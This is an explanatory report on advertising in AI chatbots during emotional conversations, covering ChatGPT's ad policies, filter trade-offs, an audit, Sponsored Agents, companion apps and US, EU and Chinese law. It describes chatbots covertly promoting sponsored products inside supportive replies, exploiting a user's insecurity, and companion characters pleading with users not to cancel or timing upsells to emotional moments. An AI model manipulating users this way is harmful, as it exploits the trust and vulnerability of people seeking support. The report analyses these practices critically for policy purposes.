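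The better defence of advertising is that it can fund free access, since the people with the fewest alternatives often can't pay. Gross and van Kolfschooten oppose the use of distress for advertising, but they point out that more than a billion people live with mental-health problems, that many lack adequate care, and that chatbots attract them partly by being free. If advertising pays for that access, a ban could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

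Free access to a general assistant, though, doesn't seem to depend on advertising in emotional conversations. OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly even though its early test kept adverts away from mental-health topics. People also use ChatGPT for recipes, travel and homework, where an advert for something like a frying pan does little harm.

Most conversations on a companion app are personal, so keeping promotion out of every emotional exchange could leave the app with almost no advertising space to sell. Few of its users subscribe, and if it relied more on subscriptions, its income would depend on users not leaving. Users who try to cancel on Nomi and Replika already get objections from their characters.

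## What chatbot companies allow in and around emotional conversations

OpenAI shows adverts in ChatGPT but has promised to keep them away from conversations in which someone is grieving, lonely or in distress. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has promised to show no adverts. Neither company lets sponsors pay to be mentioned in a reply, so a paid recommendation of Pearlby by the chatbot would break both companies' rules. An advert could still appear in ChatGPT beside a personal conversation that a filter misclassified as ordinary, and neither company's rules cover selling its own paid plans.

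### What OpenAI promised at launch

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had insisted it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Before the test began, US senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI warning that adverts could exploit users' emotional connection with the chatbot.

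The test started in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) contains four rules that matter for emotional conversations:

- Every advert carries a "sponsored" label and appears apart from the answer.
- Adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Accounts get no adverts if the user has given an age under 18 or OpenAI predicts that they are under 18.
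- Adverts do not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

OpenAI promised that the independence of answers would "always remain true", but it introduced the last two rules with the words "during our test" and has since relaxed the last one. Users can avoid adverts by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer messages a day on Free.

Anyone can check the first rule by looking at the screen, but the second is much harder to check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users have no access to OpenAI's training data or methods, so they can't find out whether it has adjusted the answers to favour a product. A researcher could compare how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after the company starts advertising, though the company's popularity might change for other reasons in the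 meantime. Asking ChatGPT is not a reliable way to check. When a trade journalist tried it in the first week, OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

The age rule works only if OpenAI knows or correctly guesses a user's age. An OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that the next round of testing would include logged-out users, who have no account with an age attached.

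In March, OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. This is weak evidence about people in distress. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, book shoppers were as satisfied with a chatbot that secretly pushed certain books as with a neutral one. A low dismissal rate could mean that people liked the adverts, didn't mind them, or never looked at them.

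### From forbidden topics to sensitive situations

OpenAI published its first full set of advertising rules in March and had revised them seven times by November 20. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes by mid-August. The table, based on the change log in OpenAI's *Ad policies*, lists the changes that most affect personal conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Rule or change | Effect on someone who confides in ChatGPT |
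|---|---|---|
| February | No adverts near health or mental health | A question about poor sleep should bring up no advert |
| April | No automatic block on medical, legal and financial advice | The same question can bring up an advert unless the conversation is sensitive |
| July | Clearer lists of eligible health and financial products | Some approved American companies can advertise supplements, cosmetic procedures or personal loans |
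| November | More detail on where adverts may appear | The examples of off-limits conversations include grief, loneliness and relationship distress |

In February, whether an advert could appear depended on the subject of the conversation. Since April, it has depended more on the person's situation. An advert could now appear alongside a medical question such as "How many hours of sleep does an adult need?", but should still not appear alongside "I haven't slept since my father died."

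The November version calls such cases "sensitive user contexts" and divides them into three groups. The first is unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, for example when it replaces human support. The second covers serious health conditions of the user, a relative or a close friend, and significant mental distress in a specific person. The third is personal vulnerability, which includes grief, loneliness, coercion, unstable housing and serious financial hardship. OpenAI describes the November changes as clarifications of existing policy, so it may have applied these categories earlier.

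The new approach could protect the user with the wedding photos better than a ban on health topics did, because a rule about vulnerability might cover their message. But OpenAI's examples don't include insecurity about one's looks, and the company says a passing reference to something sensitive does not necessarily rule out adverts. "I look awful in every photo" could reasonably be read as either a passing complaint or the point of the message.

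On a help page, OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether adverts will appear in sensitive chats. In its policies, the company promises only to keep adverts out of "certain conversations", and it includes a procedure for adverts that get through by mistake. The policies are closer to what any filter can achieve, but a worried user is more likely to read the help page.

Separate rules cover the adverts themselves. OpenAI bans diet pills, adverts that imitate ChatGPT's voice, and health-related products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". Approved dental services can advertise in the United States, and whitening strips with no medical claims would probably count as an ordinary consumer product. An advert that read "A brighter smile in a week" might well pass all these checks. If it did, only the placement filter could stop it from appearing under the wedding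 message.

### When distress appears in a chat about something else

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what to wear to an office party. It suggests a dark green dress, and an advert for a dress-hire company appears below the reply. The user then writes that they might not go, because nobody at work would notice if they stayed at home. The filter can block adverts from that point on, but the first one appeared before there was anything to detect.

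A conversation that starts with a sensitive subject and moves to an ordinary one is also hard to classify. OpenAI's rules require the filter to consider whether the sensitive subject is central to the discussion. If a user mentions a divorce in the first message and spends the next twenty asking about curtains, they may only want to talk about curtains, or they may find choosing them the hardest part of moving out alone.

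Sensitive conversations are also hard to detect because people can describe distress in ordinary words. "I never sleep on Sunday nights" could be about late coffee or a manager who shouts. The NYU Stern article raises the question of how a language model could recognise sensitive material among the billions of highly personal questions people submit daily. Software can be useful without recognising every case, but someone has to decide which mistakes to tolerate.

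In a made-up example, 10,000 conversations begin with work, sleep or clothes, and 300 of them turn out to involve real distress. OpenAI could set its filter to be relaxed or cautious.

| | Relaxed filter | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed conversations it blocks | 180 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Distressed conversations it misses | 120 | 30 |
| Ordinary conversations it blocks by mistake | 97 of 9,700 | 970 of 9,700 |
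| Conversations that can still carry adverts | 9,723 | 8,760 |

The cautious filter protects 90 more distressed people but removes 963 conversations, or 10%, from those in which OpenAI can sell adverts. If an advert earns 5 cents per conversation, this costs about $48, or 53 cents per person protected. Losing 10% would cost a business that earns $1 billion a year $100 million, even though 53 cents per person seems cheap. At a billion such conversations a week, even the cautious filter would miss 3 million distressed ones.

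In its policies, OpenAI has not published how often its filter makes either kind of mistake. Those two rates would be more informative than a longer list of examples of what the filter should catch, because they would show what it actually catches.

An operator could also wait several messages before showing any advert, to give the filter more text to assess. It could stop all adverts for a day or two after a distressed conversation. Both measures would cost some revenue and require the operator to record, at least briefly, that a particular person seemed vulnerable. An advertiser might value that information, so the filter is safe only if its results never reach the system that chooses adverts.

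### How past chats and customer lists affect adverts

A filter that checks only the current conversation doesn't stop earlier ones from affecting which adverts appear. Someone could write about loneliness on Monday and ask for a soup recipe on Tuesday, and the recipe chat would be eligible for adverts. In the February test, OpenAI matched adverts to both the current topic and past chats. Tang and colleagues mention a broader risk, that what people tell a chatbot influences the adverts they see elsewhere.

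KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), a German article on OpenAI's European privacy policy, describes two kinds of advertising. Personalised adverts draw on earlier chats and account data, and require the user's consent. Generic adverts draw on the current chat, the user's location, the device type and the time of day. For these, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires no consent. A European who refuses personalisation could therefore still get an advert based on a message about sleeplessness and the time it was sent, if the filter lets it through. The policy also mentions a free version without adverts but with additional restrictions.

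Advertisers can also influence who sees an advert by submitting "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product would be relevant, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Pearlby might submit "getting ready for a wedding". A hint does not guarantee that the advert will appear in any conversation, but OpenAI's auction is based on relevance as well as the bid. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

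Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches with its users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes tests in which the news site 404 Media bought its own adverts in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that an advertiser can aim adverts at a list only if at least 25,000 users match, and that the advertiser cannot see who matched. This protects individuals from being singled out, but it would not stop a seller of sleep aids with enough past customers from reaching them in chats about recipes, where nothing in the conversation would trigger a filter.

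### An outside audit of ChatGPT's adverts

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of these adverts on August 5. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, then ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three adverts per 100 conversations.

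The adverts were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. This is the best independent evidence that ChatGPT's adverts look like advertising, but an advert's position doesn't show whether advertisers influence the wording of the answers. Most adverts promoted a company rather than a particular product, and retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them. The audit's reported findings do not include how often adverts appeared in emotional conversations.

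The most surprising finding concerns income. For every extra $1,000 of household income associated with an account, the odds of seeing an advert were multiplied by 0.98. The effect of one step is tiny, but the steps compound:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

An account associated with $30,000 more income therefore had a little over half the odds of being shown an advert. If 3% of the richer account's conversations carried an advert, about 5% of the poorer account's would. The income pattern held across racial groups. The audit found no significant link between race and adverts, though the researchers warn that their sample was too small to settle that question.

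The researchers cannot explain the income gap and do not accuse OpenAI of targeting poorer people. Advertisers may have chosen certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversation. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, October 2026) returns to the question of who sees the adverts. The gap could be wider among real users, because those who can afford a higher plan see no adverts.

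Marketing firms publish larger figures. Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026) reports that SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm, tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found adverts in 25% to 30% of commercial queries. The firm chose prompts that suggest an interest in buying, which probably explains most of the difference from the audit. The firm also benefits when companies take ChatGPT seriously as a place to advertise.

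Adverts do not always fit the conversation, a problem that MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) covered in August. An irrelevant advert in a personal chat is evidence that a filter failed, but not that anyone was trying to exploit the user. An advert for car insurance under a message about a break-up is tactless, but one for a dating service would be more worrying because it would suggest that the system had detected the break-up and shown the advert anyway.

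### Sponsored Agents

On September 16, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of Sponsored Agents. Users who click on certain adverts can start a conversation with a business-sponsored chatbot. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, the conversation takes place inside ChatGPT, is labelled, and is separate from the user's earlier one. Users can describe what they need, ask questions and follow a link to the company's website. Selected American advertisers are taking part.

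MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes how a business could use such an agent to answer questions, recommend products and collect potential customers' details.

If Pearlby sponsored a conversation, users would enter it by clicking on an advert, and a label would identify it as commercial. They would have good reason to expect a sales pitch and could leave without losing the supportive conversation they had started with. In a covert mention, the same chatbot that comforted users makes the sales pitch, and users get no notice that its role has changed.

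An open sales conversation can still be very persuasive. In Velez and colleagues' political experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions far more than eight weeks of covert mentions did. If the user told Pearlby's agent about the wedding, the agent could ask whether their smile was what bothered them, which would be just as unkind with the label.

OpenAI's usual checks are also harder to apply to a conversation. Before an ordinary advert runs, OpenAI reviews its title, text, images and landing page, but nobody can review in advance what a Sponsored Agent will write to a particular user. The November version of the policies does not mention Sponsored Agents. OpenAI could test each agent with simulated customers, some of them distressed, and require it to stop selling when a person discloses a crisis.

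Other adverts are also becoming less fixed. 최's South Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (2026) describes a feature that adapts an advert's wording to the conversation. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format, with example screens in which an advert appears while ChatGPT generates an image. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a photo of themselves might see an advert while they wait.

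These changes bring adverts closer to the conversation without putting them in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI wrote in August that it would also explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Despite the similar wording, this may refer to formats such as Sponsored Agents rather than native advertising, because OpenAI repeated in the same announcement that adverts are always labelled and separate.

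OpenAI has a strong financial reason to keep adding advert formats. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aims for $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. In August, the adverts were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Even if they had earned at that rate since launch, they would have had to earn at nearly six times that rate for the rest of the year to reach the 2026 goal.

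### Anthropic's refusal

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers will contain no product placements users did not ask for.

People reveal more to chatbots than to search engines. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found that an appreciable portion were sensitive or deeply personal. Anthropic also argues that nobody yet understands well how the goals developers give a model shape its specific behaviours, so a model with an advertising goal could act in unexpected ways.

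Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertising would consider stress, habits and the bedroom, depending on what seemed most useful. One that depended on advertising would also consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. The two aims may often lead to the same answer, but the user could not tell when they didn't.

This argument applies to adverts that affect the answers, which OpenAI forbids. Anthropic's objection to separate adverts is that a company selling advertising earns more when people spend more time in the product, even if a short conversation would have helped them most. That is a fair concern, but subscriptions do not remove it, since companion apps funded by subscriptions also use pleas to keep users from leaving.

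Anthropic also predicts that once a company depends on advertising, the advertising tends to expand and blur boundaries that were clear at first. Since February, OpenAI has opened more subjects to adverts and added new formats, which supports part of this prediction, but there is no evidence that it has broken the boundary around ChatGPT's answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the same case in a commercial in which a therapist figure gives someone advice and then pitches a dating service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI's rules forbid such pitches. The dispute became public days before ChatGPT's adverts launched, and eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* connects it with that year's Super Bowl.

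Altman was right about the rules. A pitch in the therapist's own voice would break the promise to keep adverts separate from answers, and OpenAI's current policies ban adverts for dating apps. The later audit also found nothing like the scene in the commercial. The commercial was therefore unfair as a description of ChatGPT, but it accurately depicted covert promotion in a supportive conversation, where a person asks for help and the adviser uses their trust to sell something.

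Both companies were also defending the way they make money. OpenAI needs revenue from a free service that more than a billion people use each week. Anthropic earns money from business contracts and subscriptions, so giving up adverts probably costs it less. The promise also sets Claude apart from its largest competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It has not ruled out changing its policy, and promises to explain why if it does.

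Claude can help people find and buy products when they ask, and Anthropic says its only incentive in such cases is to give a helpful answer. Anthropic's pledge bans third-party promotion but not upsells, so an offer of a paid Claude plan in the middle of a personal conversation would not violate it. OpenAI's advertising policies also deal with outside advertisers and would not prevent a similar offer in ChatGPT.

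### Google, Meta and the companion apps

Google's approach to advertising varies between its AI products. Its AI Mode, which answers search queries conversationally, shows adverts about as often as ChatGPT does, according to SE Ranking's figures. The Gemini app had no sponsored buttons in its answers in spring 2026, but Search Engine Land reported then that Google was not ruling them out. Google had said in January that it had "no current plans" for adverts in Gemini, a much weaker commitment than Anthropic's. The difference will matter to people who confide in Gemini only if Google starts showing adverts there.

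Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise adverts across its apps, so it can earn money from a personal conversation without promoting anything in it. A user who mentions their teeth might see an advert for whitening strips on Instagram the next day, and might never connect it to the conversation. A rule like OpenAI's placement policy, which covers only adverts near a conversation, would not address this.

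Companion services such as Character.AI, Replika and xAI's animated characters mostly sell upgrades to the companion itself, though Character.AI's privacy policy also mentions tailored advertising. Campaign groups allege that Replika makes its offers at emotional moments.

A ban on adverts near emotional conversations would do little for Replika's users, since the company that runs the companion also sells the upgrades. A useful rule for such apps would restrict what the companion may do, such as by barring it from mentioning upgrades when a user is upset or trying to leave. The operator could put offers on a separate screen, in the company's name and without a picture of the companion.

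## What the law requires

A paid recommendation that a chatbot passes off as its own advice is probably already illegal in the United States and the European Union, because general consumer law covers hidden advertising in any medium. Lawmakers have also begun to write rules specifically for chatbots, but the rules that restrict adverts or upsells mostly protect users of therapy-like chatbots or people under 18. They may not cover an adult who tells a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT about a wedding they dread.

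### Utah's rules for mental-health chatbots

Utah's HB 452, which took effect on May 7, 2025, deals directly with advertising in supportive conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces the law to consultations by the state's AI office and to an agreement about a student mental-health chatbot under the state's program for testing AI products.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chapter of the state's code, applies to chatbots that meet two conditions. The chatbot must use AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Its supplier must also present it as able to provide therapy or help people manage or treat mental-health conditions, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. Apps that only play scripted meditations are exempt, as are tools that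 only analyse what people write in order to connect them with a human therapist.

A supplier that uses an emotional-support chatbot to advertise a specific product during a conversation must clearly and conspicuously identify the advert as an advert. It must also disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product.

The rule on targeting is stricter. A supplier may not use what the user types to decide whether to show an advert, which product to advertise, or how to present the advert, even if the advert is labelled. A therapy app could show every user the same labelled advert for a mattress, but it could not show it only to users who mention trouble sleeping.

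Utah's advertising rules make an exception for adverts promoting the chatbot itself, but it covers only the decision whether to show one. Read literally, the exception lets an app wait until a user writes that they feel alone before it offers its paid plan, but the app may not reword the offer to mention the loneliness. Campaign groups accuse Replika of timing its offers to emotional moments, and Utah's rules seem to permit that timing even in a therapy app.

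The rules also allow a chatbot to recommend help from a licensed professional, including a named one, but this exception doesn't cover meditation apps or supplements. Without it, the law might discourage the most useful suggestion a chatbot can make to somebody in trouble. But the exception has no condition about payment, so an app that sells sessions with its own therapists could apparently steer users towards them without disclosing its interest, unless another law required it to.

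A separate section bars suppliers from selling users' messages or identifiable health information, or sharing them with third parties. It makes a few exceptions for health information, such as when a provider requests it with the user's consent. The section would cover the kind of data sharing that led to the Federal Trade Commission's order against BetterHelp.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation or take it to court. A judge can order the supplier to stop, give up the money it made by breaking the law, and compensate consumers. Disobeying an order can cost up to $5,000 each time. The chapter does not give users a right to sue. A web search found no case under the chapter, though a warning or a small settlement could easily go unreported.

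How much the fines deter operators depends on what counts as one violation, which the chapter does not define. Suppose an operator earns an average of 9 cents per unlabelled mention. If every mention is a violation, fining the operator for one mention in 28,000 would cancel out its revenue. If a whole campaign is a single violation, the operator would earn back the fine after about 28,000 mentions, though a judge could still take the revenue.

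### The wedding replies in a therapy app

Suppose the user with the wedding photos lives in Utah and writes to a therapy app that HB 452 clearly covers. The table shows how the two main advertising rules apply to the four versions of the reply.

| Reply | Disclosure | Use of the user's message | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with a separate "Sponsored" banner | Probably sufficient | Illegal if the message influenced the choice of advert | Legal only if the app would have shown it anyway |
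| Labelled suggestion | Sufficient if "(Sponsored)" is conspicuous enough | The message prompted the suggestion | Illegal |
| Unlabelled suggestion | Missing | The message prompted the suggestion | Illegal |
| Suggestion tied to the insecurity | Missing | The message shaped both the choice of product and the wording | Illegal |

A supportive reply nearly always responds to what the user has just written, so a sponsored product that fits the reply will nearly always break the targeting rule. For therapy apps, Utah has in effect banned relevant paid suggestions while leaving irrelevant labelled adverts legal. The rule also addresses tailoring a pitch to the user's message, which disclosure can't fix, so the remark about the user's teeth would be illegal even with a label.

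### Whether the law reaches a general assistant

Whether the law covers ChatGPT or Gemini depends mostly on what a reasonable person would believe they can do. The definition does not require that their makers intended them for mental-health support, and someone could reasonably believe that ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety.

However, the definition covers a whole technology rather than individual conversations. If ChatGPT were a mental-health chatbot, it would still be one when it suggested a recipe, and matching a frying-pan advert to that recipe would be illegal in Utah. A court may doubt that legislators intended this, and could limit the definition to products that people generally regard as therapy, or to conversations that resemble therapy. The wedding message might then fall outside the definition, since disliking one's photos is not a mental-health condition.

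A "therapist" character on Character.AI fits the definition better, because its name suggests that it can provide therapy. A companion such as Replika is harder to classify.

Utah nearly extended the labelling duty to companion chatbots. HB 438 passed the state's House by 68 votes to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate in March 2026, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. A late draft of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required a clear label on every advert. It covered only chatbots that present themselves as primarily useful for companionship or a continuing relationship, so it probably would not have applied to general assistants. It also defined an advert as something a third party pays for, which would have excluded upsells.

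The draft also restricted "targeted advertising" to minors, but that term excluded adverts based on a user's activity in the operator's own app. An operator could still have matched an advert to what a lonely teenager said in a chat.

### The federal test of deception

General consumer law still applies where HB 452 does not. Katie Hass, director of Utah's consumer-protection division, promised in KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* that "The chatbot did it" would be no excuse for deceptive practices.

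Federal law also bans deceptive practices. Under the test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in a 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

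The unlabelled Pearlby suggestion probably meets all three. It leaves out the payment, and an omission can mislead. A user who has just received several kind sentences can reasonably take the next one as advice.

If a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A sponsor that pays to appear when people feel bad about their looks is arguably targeting those people, so the operator could not rely on how a calm, sceptical shopper would read the reply.

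The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues offers some evidence that hidden sponsorship is material, since some people gave up their book once they learned which books were sponsored.

Under the FTC's 2015 policy on adverts that look like other content, an advert can be deceptive because its format hides who is behind it, even if every claim about the product is true. The FTC judges the overall impression, and a label helps only if people notice and understand it. The labelled Pearlby suggestion could therefore still be deceptive, since many users may overlook the label.

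The version about the user's teeth also implies that their teeth, which the chatbot has never seen, are spoiling the photos. The FTC could treat that as a misleading claim with or without a label.

FTC staff applied similar reasoning to chatbots in a 2023 post. It advised companies to make clear when a commercial relationship steers an answer towards a product. Staff guidance cannot create or remove a legal duty, so a case would depend on the deception test whether or not the FTC has withdrawn the post.

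The test is less useful against a companion chatbot that pleads with users to buy an upgrade, because the price is visible and many users know the character is software. A regulator would have to show that reasonable users believed something false about the character, or argue that the plea was unfair for other reasons.

### New state laws protect mainly children

Many states have passed chatbot laws, but these laws do not commonly address advertising. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts 11 states with such laws by June 2026. The laws typically require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of self-harm, with extra protections for minors. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states that enacted companion-chatbot rules in 2026 alone.

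California's SB 1119 has detailed rules on selling to children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the law. The advertising rules probably affect OpenAI little, since it already tries to keep ads away from under-18s.

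The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a clear label on any advert shown to a child. An operator may not target adverts using personal information from the child's chat. The operator may use the child's age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session, but may not build a profile from this information.

A 15-year-old who asks which whitening strips are safe has expressed an interest in a product, so a labelled advert for strips could be legal. If the teenager instead writes "I look awful in every photo", the operator should not use that message to promote Pearlby, because it expresses no interest in a product. Many messages will be ambiguous, such as "How do people get their teeth so white?", which could be a shopping question or an expression of the same insecurity.

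Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from asking a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The same requirement applies to discouraging breaks, excessive flattery, and encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

The provision on adverts in conversation exempts product recommendations that a user explicitly requests, so a chatbot can recommend a bicycle lock to a child who asks for a good one. The exemption does not obviously allow hidden payment for that recommendation, because the separate duty to label advertising has no such exemption.

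An earlier draft of the California law would have required operators to prevent chatbots from advertising products during conversation, according to an analysis by the state legislature. The final law allows such advertising under conditions. Public prosecutors can enforce these conditions, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue.

The child protections could indirectly benefit some adults. An operator that does not determine users' ages as the law prescribes must apply these protections, including the advertising rules, to everyone. An operator that wants to target adults therefore has a reason to determine which users are adults.

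Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The House version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), has almost the same ban on purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship. It also bars a chatbot from simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to leave or to delete their account. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that both rules are in the final law, which allows private lawsuits. The rules apply when the operator knows the user is under 18 or when the chatbot is directed at minors.

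The wording on purchases may not cover softer pitches. "Upgrade, or I'll forget you" plainly makes payment a condition of the relationship. "I'd love to remember our talks better" may not, although a lonely 14-year-old could take it the same way.

Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that California and Washington define companion chatbots by their capabilities, so their definitions could include tutors and general assistants. Oregon's definition is narrower because it requires, among other things, that the system be designed to ask unprompted questions about emotional topics.

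| Law | Chatbots covered | Users protected | Sponsored products | Upsells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452, in force | Therapy-like chatbots | Everyone | Label required, no targeting from messages | Timing may depend on messages, wording may not |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Companion chatbots, broadly defined | Mainly under-18s | Label required, limited targeting | No purchases framed as necessary for the relationship |
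| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Companion chatbots, broadly defined | Under-18s for the sales rule | No specific rule | No purchases framed as necessary for the relationship |

At the federal level, Senator Ed Markey questioned seven large AI companies in 2026 about how they protect users from advertising. Ji and colleagues note that he also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The ban would go further than California's law, which lets children see labelled adverts, but it would not protect adults.

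State rules also face federal resistance. KSL reports that the administration wants to regulate AI nationally instead of state by state, and that the White House called a different Utah bill on the most powerful AI models "unfixable". That bill died in March, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by then.

### Europe's harm thresholds and China's draft

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under strict conditions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

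A hidden Pearlby promotion might meet every condition except the last, because buying a $30 box of strips is hard to call significant harm. A companion that persuaded someone to spend their rent money over several months would be a stronger case, because the Act covers harm that builds up over time.

Another ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Severe depression might count as a disability, and serious debt is an economic vulnerability, but feeling ugly before a wedding fits none of these categories well.

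Older consumer law therefore seems more useful against ordinary covert promotion. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from hiding the commercial intent of a message if doing so is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. This rule applies even if there is no significant harm. The directive also bans undisclosed paid promotion in "editorial content in the media" outright, though it is unclear whether a private chatbot reply counts as editorial content.

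The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation, and in its work programme it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act would not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on a text.

China's internet regulator has addressed emotional pressure more directly. Its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services would have barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions, which could include purchases. The clause did not require significant harm. However, it would have left the regulator to decide largely for itself which decisions were unreasonable, and final rules may differ from the draft.

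### Labels, bans and a duty of loyalty

Legislators who want to go further could require better labels, ban promotion in certain settings, or make operators put users' interests first. The table shows how each option would apply to the wedding replies and a companion's plea for an upgrade.

| Promotion | Labelling rule | Ban in emotional conversations | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate banner | Legal | Illegal | Probably legal |
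| Labelled suggestion | Legal | Illegal | Legal if the chatbot would have made it without payment |
| Unlabelled suggestion | Illegal | Illegal | Probably illegal |
| Suggestion tied to the insecurity | Legal once labelled | Illegal | Illegal |
| Companion's plea for an upgrade | Legal if the sale is clear | Depends on whether the ban covers the operator's own products | Illegal if it exploits the user's attachment |

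A rule requiring chatbots to label paid promotions is the easiest remedy to enforce. It can apply to every conversation, so nobody has to decide whether a user is distressed, and a regulator can check compliance by reading the reply and the sponsor's contract. It also leaves adults free to accept a useful suggestion. But it protects only users who see the label and then treat the advice differently, and in experiments labels have barely reduced persuasion. An operator could also label a promotion correctly and still have its chatbot tell an unhappy user that their teeth are the problem.

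A ban on product promotion in certain settings protects even users who are too upset to notice a label. It also removes the operator's incentive to work out which feelings lead users to buy which products. Utah's targeting rule comes close to such a ban for therapy apps.

The best argument against bans is that advertising pays for access. Ji and colleagues examine the trade-off in a mathematical model of one company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Consumers differ in how much they value better answers, a quantity the model calls θ. If the company can sell only subscriptions, it offers useful service only to people for whom this expression is positive:

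v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of consumers whose value is θ or lower, and f(θ) measures how common that value is. The part after the minus sign is the revenue the company loses on its expensive plans when a better cheap plan draws consumers away from them. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expression becomes 2θ − 1, which is positive only when θ is above one half, so the company would offer nothing useful to the half of consumers who value its service least.

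Advertising revenue can make some of those people worth serving, but advertising also makes the answers less useful, for example by steering users towards products that suit them less well. In some versions of the model, consumers as a whole are better off with a moderate limit on advertising than with a total ban or no limit. Compared with a subscription-only service, some people on fully ad-funded plans do better, while those on partly ad-funded and ad-free plans do worse.

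This is a reason to doubt a total ban, but a weaker reason to doubt a ban limited to emotional conversations, which would cost general assistants far less than companion apps. The model also includes neither distressed users nor regretted purchases, so it can't show how strict the limit should be where those matter most. The harder practical problem is deciding which conversations the ban should cover. A ban limited to therapy apps is clear but misses the assistants that most people use, and a ban that depends on the user's mood needs a filter that will make mistakes.

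A duty of loyalty would require the operator to put the user's interest ahead of its own when the two conflict, much as a lawyer must for a client. Its main advantage is that it addresses the conflict of interest directly. It could cover a steered question, a manipulative upsell or an invented flaw, none of which a label fixes, and it would apply to therapy apps and general assistants alike.

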